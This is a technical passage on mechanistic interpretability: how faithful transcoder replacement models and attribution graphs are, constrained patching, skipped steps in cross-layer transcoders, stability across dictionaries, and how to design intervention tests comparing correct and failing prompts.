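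### Measurements of mechanistic faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their replacement models follow the original. In the hardest test, they ran the 18-layer replacement model on its own, and it matched the original's most likely token half the time. A single error at any step can spoil the output, but a matching token can still come from a different mechanism.

Their other tests changed something inside the model and compared the responses. Switching off features one at a time gave the correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effect, and few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. However, both quantities ignore signs, so the correlation doesn't show that the graphs correctly predict which features become stronger or weaker.

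They also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared what followed in later layers. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the original's activations and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in the replacement's, the two measures are

$$\cos = \frac{\Delta^{\top}\hat{\Delta}}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\Delta}\rVert}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\lVert\hat{\Delta}-\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

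Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the changes, while the error also depends on their sizes. One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 would have an error of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so these figures are consistent with the replacement getting the size about right.

The discrepancies grew over later layers. The sizes diverged much more than the directions, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation factor is responsible, because the original model recalculates it after a change and the local replacement model does not. They held attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test does not measure disagreement caused by changes in attention.

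These results give stronger support to a graph difference that involves one step between nearby layers than to one that involves a long chain from a name in an early layer to the answer. Many graphs also yield no clear account. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. A contrast pair needs two readable graphs, so if the chances for the two prompts were independent, about 6% of pairs would qualify. The real share is probably higher because similar prompts tend to give similar graphs, although the failing prompt's graph may be harder to read.

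### Constrained patching

Researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model rather than in the local replacement model. *DifFRACT* points out that the result of a change in the replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model.

Features of a cross-layer transcoder are awkward to change because each one writes to many layers. Adding a feature's decoder vectors at each of these layers as the model runs could count its effect twice. For example, adding the vector at layer 2 may change what the original model computes at layer 3, and adding the vector at layer 3 would then supply the same effect again.

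Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record its MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns. Then they choose a group of features $G$, new activations $a'$ and a range of layers. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, they calculate

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + \sum_{i\in G}(a'_i-a_i)\,d_i^{\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output and $d_i^{\ell}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes to that layer. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, whatever arrives from earlier layers, and let the MLP layers after the range respond freely. Attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.

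Under this procedure, direct edges are almost certain to pass the test. Suppose that feature A has an edge of 2.0 to feature B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of token X. A researcher sets A to zero over a range that extends to the layer where B takes its input. If the normalisation factor stays the same, B's input must fall by 2.0, because the calculation uses the same decoder vectors, attention patterns and encoder vector that gave the edge its weight. Passing the test therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it does not show that the original model uses B.

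The effects on C and X are a real test because the original model's neurons after the range must respond to the change roughly as the transcoder features would. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this can fail if the indirect path does not exist in the original model or if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect.

The choice of range can also hide a real effect. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" act mainly through features that promote parts of the acronym, in layers 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the acronym features cannot respond, and "Analytics" seems to matter less than it does.

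Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range after each change and so includes knock-on effects. But it relies on the transcoder to predict these effects, and the transcoder's errors accumulate with each recalculation. Iterative patching is therefore less suitable for checking whether the original model behaves as the transcoder predicts.

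Hanna and Ameisen tested an indirect path in the Qwen-3 models by blocking it. They repeated their interventions on the noun features with all other features frozen, so that these could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the noun features now lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. The noun features must therefore work partly through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs had suggested.

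### What large interventions imply

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to multiply a feature's activation by −1 or several times that. In the acronym example, multiplying the activation of the group that promotes the letter A by −1 made little difference, but multiplying it by −5 changed the result. That group contained a single feature and acted through another group. Adding a feature that was inactive on the prompt often required an activation far above its normal range.

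The researchers suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Constrained patching does not change a feature's contributions to layers after the patched range. Some of the concept may also be in the error nodes, which interventions on features do not alter.

A large intervention can repair a failure even when the natural difference between the graphs explains little of it. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2.0 above the wrong one's on the correct prompt and 1.0 below it on the failing prompt, a gap of 3.0. Restoring a group of features to their values on the correct prompt closes 0.6 of the gap, so the right answer still trails by 0.4. Applying five times that change might close the whole gap, but the natural difference still accounts for only a fifth of it.

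If the response is proportional, a group that needs $k$ times its natural change to close the gap accounts for about $1/k$ of the gap. But the response may not be proportional. Che and Li's unknown-entity feature caused many abstentions at extreme values but almost none at natural ones, so extrapolating from the strong intervention would have overstated the feature's ordinary role.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the severity of an intervention as part of the claim under test. In one of its examples, exchanging a tenth of the coordinates tests a different claim from exchanging half of them. By the same reasoning, a study that repairs a failure should report the effect at natural activations and the smallest change that worked, as well as the most successful change.

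### Exchanging Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues ran the Dallas and Oakland prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their experiment is a good example of how to test a difference between graphs. As in Gemma-2 2B, one graph had features for Texas where the other had features for California.

The features were labelled and grouped before any effects were measured. On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote naming a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those instead and left the Texas features largely unchanged. The two parts of the question therefore seemed to follow separate paths, as they did in the graph.

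Next, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is much stronger evidence than a change to some other answer, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated.

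*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the features in this experiment belong to the transcoder, while the effect appears in the original model's output. The experiment shows that the original model responds to a California direction as expected, but not that it stores California as the same separate unit. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required larger activations, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

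The California features might instead just promote the word "Sacramento", whatever the question. As a control, one could insert them into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If they represent the state, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

A researcher could use the same design to locate a failure. Suppose the model names the wrong capital for a small Texan town but the right one for Dallas. The researcher could copy the activations of the Texas features from the Dallas prompt into the failing one. If the model then answered "Austin", the failure would probably lie in identifying the state. If the Texas features were just as active on the failing prompt before the change, the researcher should look at a later step.

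### Skipped steps

This test depends on the transcoder having features for the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that cross-layer transcoders tend to replace several steps with one. The researchers showed this in a tiny model whose mechanism they built by hand.

The model takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

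$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and its second layer computes

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. Likewise, if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The output $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ.

Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. But the original model needs its second-layer neuron, which computes the answer from the intermediate results.

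The training penalty favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature based on its activation and the length of its decoder vectors when joined into a single vector. A feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4}=2$, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. An active feature can therefore write to further layers with little added penalty, while a separate feature for a later step incurs its own penalty.

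A shortcut can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if it reconstructs the training data perfectly. Four features, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and three others that reverse one or both of the differences, give the right answer for all 16 permitted inputs. But if $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original model outputs 1 and these features output 0.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs in a software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no such features and looked more like a memorised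 lookup.

Those verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with similar lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This makes a general mechanism plausible, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right. Critics have also replied that the example may be a single missing feature. The researchers answer that the penalty makes such omissions likely in general. Another reply is that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard may be enough for predicting the model's behavior, but not for finding the step where it failed.

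Skipped steps are especially troublesome for contrast pairs. Suppose the original model completes the second step on only one prompt, but the transcoder's shortcut writes the right result on both. The features would look alike in the two graphs. On the failing prompt, an error node would cancel the shortcut's contribution, so the failure would appear only as a larger error. Rebuilding both graphs with per-layer transcoders might reveal the missing step.

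### Replication on a known circuit

Researchers understand few circuits in language models well enough to check a graph against them. One exception is the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to compare years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the second year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had previously identified MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

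Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to this task. The transcoder matched the model's most likely token 59% of the time. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely outputs, and measured each feature's contribution for every possible starting year.

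They found relevant features, including several that are active before larger numbers in ordinary text. But some did not adjust to the starting year as the original neurons do. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and promoted endings from about 10 to 30.

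The transcoder may divide one general comparison into many features, each covering a narrow range. If so, the graphs for 1711 and 1760 would contain different features even if the same neurons made the comparison on both prompts. Someone comparing the graphs could mistake this division for a change in the model's mechanism.

The replication was limited to features selected from a single prompt, and the researchers measured each feature's direct contribution separately, so a group of features might follow the starting year better than any one of them does. The results are better evidence that the graph helps find relevant features than that each feature is part of the original mechanism.

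### Neurons and transcoder features

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features directly with the neurons they replace. One of their measures was the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output of an MLP layer would change in response to a small change in each input. A transcoder can reproduce the layer's output and still have a different Jacobian, in which case it would wrongly predict how the output changes when the input does.

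In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The features that closely copy single neurons reached about 0.3 alone, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Almost all the agreement on how the layer responds to small changes therefore came from the features that copy neurons.

The copies also reappeared much more reliably than other features when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start. Of roughly 32,000 features, about 8,100 were copies of neurons, and 7,600 of these (94%) had a close match in the second transcoder, compared with about 2,200 (9%) of the other 24,000. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 had a close match, so making the dictionary larger added few stable features.

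In one kind of transcoder, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. This suggests that some of what a feature responds to is left over from initialisation rather than learned from the model.

The copies also affected behavior. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the transcoder features that copied these neurons reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Less closely aligned features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect.

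The remaining features can still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons to isolate the colour. Transcoders also had features for particular two-word phrases in about three quarters of the cases tested, while neurons had them in almost none. The comparison of Jacobians covers only small changes, and the experiments mostly used per-layer transcoders on models of ordinary design.

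In two cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like any neuron. They consider this preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation, which fits the concern about skipped steps. A graph difference that depends on such a feature needs more support than one that involves a close copy of a neuron. A simple check is to build graphs directly from neurons and see whether the two prompts still differ at the same stage.

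### Changing the dictionary

If a difference between graphs reflects a difference in the model, it should still appear when the graphs are rebuilt with another transcoder, though the new transcoder may represent it with other features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined how much of a graph carries over between dictionaries, but it used sparse autoencoders on small Pythia models, so its figures may not apply to transcoders.

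Li trained autoencoders from several random starts and tried to reconstruct the graph from one using the features of another. Pairing each feature with at most one counterpart reconstructed 22% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. Allowing combinations of features raised this to 57%. For the part of the graph that involves active features, combinations reached 85% when they could use any feature of the second autoencoder, but 47% when limited to its active ones.

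Most of the missing part lay in features that had fallen just short of becoming active. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of top-scoring features on each token. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. When a feature from one dictionary seems to have no counterpart in another, a researcher should therefore check combinations of features and features just below the cut-off.

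The same cut-off can make two graphs from one dictionary differ more than the model's activity does. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, setting a single feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original set of active features. On one pair, its median error in predicting the new activations was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Selecting the active features again reduced the error to 0.121.

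But the more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's output. On a test of subject-verb agreement, their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another near the cut-off, the features' combined output can change more than the residual stream does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. So a feature may disappear between two graphs when the model has changed only slightly, and an analysis that ignores the error nodes would exaggerate that change.

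One way around this is to compare the direction of the whole difference instead of individual features. For a group $G$ that seems weaker on the failing prompt, a researcher could calculate

$$D = \sum_{i\in G}(a_{i,\text{c}}-a_{i,\text{f}})\,d_i$$

at a given layer, where c marks the correct prompt and f the failing one, and then do the same for the corresponding group in another dictionary. If the two vectors point in similar directions and have similar effects in the original model, the result probably doesn't depend on how either dictionary divides up the features.

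*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives some reason to expect directions to be more stable than edges. It selected circuits in Gemma 2 2B from contrasting examples, then repeated the selection with a second sample. The edges overlapped by 58% on data about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and by 77% on another dataset. The directions derived from the two samples' circuits had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, respectively. Averaging over many features makes the direction less sensitive to which edges enter the circuit. The comparison used only two samples and one dictionary, so it provides evidence about stability across prompts but not across transcoders.

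Transcoders of unequal quality can cause false differences when researchers compare models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared circuits in models of four sizes, using two kinds of transcoder. It checked how often each replacement model had the same most likely token as its original, and for the smallest model they matched 98.7% of the time. The study concluded that poor transcoders could not explain why certain circuits were absent from that model. The high match rate makes poor transcoders a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because a replacement model can produce the original's token without reproducing every step the original used.

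### Designing a convincing test

A test of a graph difference should transfer the features in both directions. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Copying the group's activations from the correct prompt into the failing prompt closes a share of the gap equal to

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{f}\leftarrow\text{c}}-m_{\text{f}}}{m_{\text{c}}-m_{\text{f}}}$$

where the arrow marks the failing prompt with the activations copied in. The reverse transfer measures how much of the same gap opens up on the correct prompt. Some invented results illustrate how to read the two together with a control:

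| Transfer | $m$ before | $m$ after | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group from correct to failing prompt | −1.0 | +0.8 | 60% |
| Group from failing to correct prompt | +2.0 | +1.4 | 20% |
| Control features from correct to failing prompt | −1.0 | −0.85 | 5% |

Restoring the group corrects the answer here, but removing it from the correct prompt still leaves the right answer ahead. So the group can support the right answer, but the correct prompt probably has other sources of support. A researcher who only restored the group might wrongly conclude that the model can't answer correctly without it.

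The control features should be in the same layers and at the same positions as the group, and changing them should alter the residual stream by the same amount. Otherwise the group's larger effect could be due to a larger change. Tests that try to break a correct answer and tests that try to repair a wrong one both need controls, because breaking an answer is easier. Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off random features sometimes made the models worse, but amplifying random features did not make them better.

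Changing the same features at other positions is another control. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhymes at the line break before the second line. They could change the ending by suppressing the planned rhyme and adding another word, but only at that line break. An effect limited to the position that the graph identifies is hard to attribute to general disruption.

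Comparing prompts with the same outcome, such as Dallas and Oakland, helps separate the cause of a failure from the content of the question. A group that explains why the model fails should differ consistently between correct and failing prompts, and much less between two correct ones. Transferring it between two correct prompts should also do little harm, unless it represents the specific person or place in the question.

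The final test needs new prompts, because features chosen to repair one failure may work only on that prompt. A researcher could choose the group of features and the intervention strength on one set of pairs, then apply both unchanged to another. Suppose control features repair 10% of failures. If the chosen group did no better than that, it would repair six or more of 20 new failures only about 1% of the time. Trying many groups on the new prompts and reporting the best one would invalidate this calculation.

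Hanna and Ameisen met several of these conditions in their experiments on "a" and "an". They switched off the noun features where the models succeeded, amplified them where the models failed, used random features as controls, and tested many prompts with a fixed rule for choosing the features. But they multiplied activations by five instead of transferring natural values from matched prompts. The experiments therefore show that amplifying the features can repair the failures, but they don't measure how much of the natural difference the features explain.
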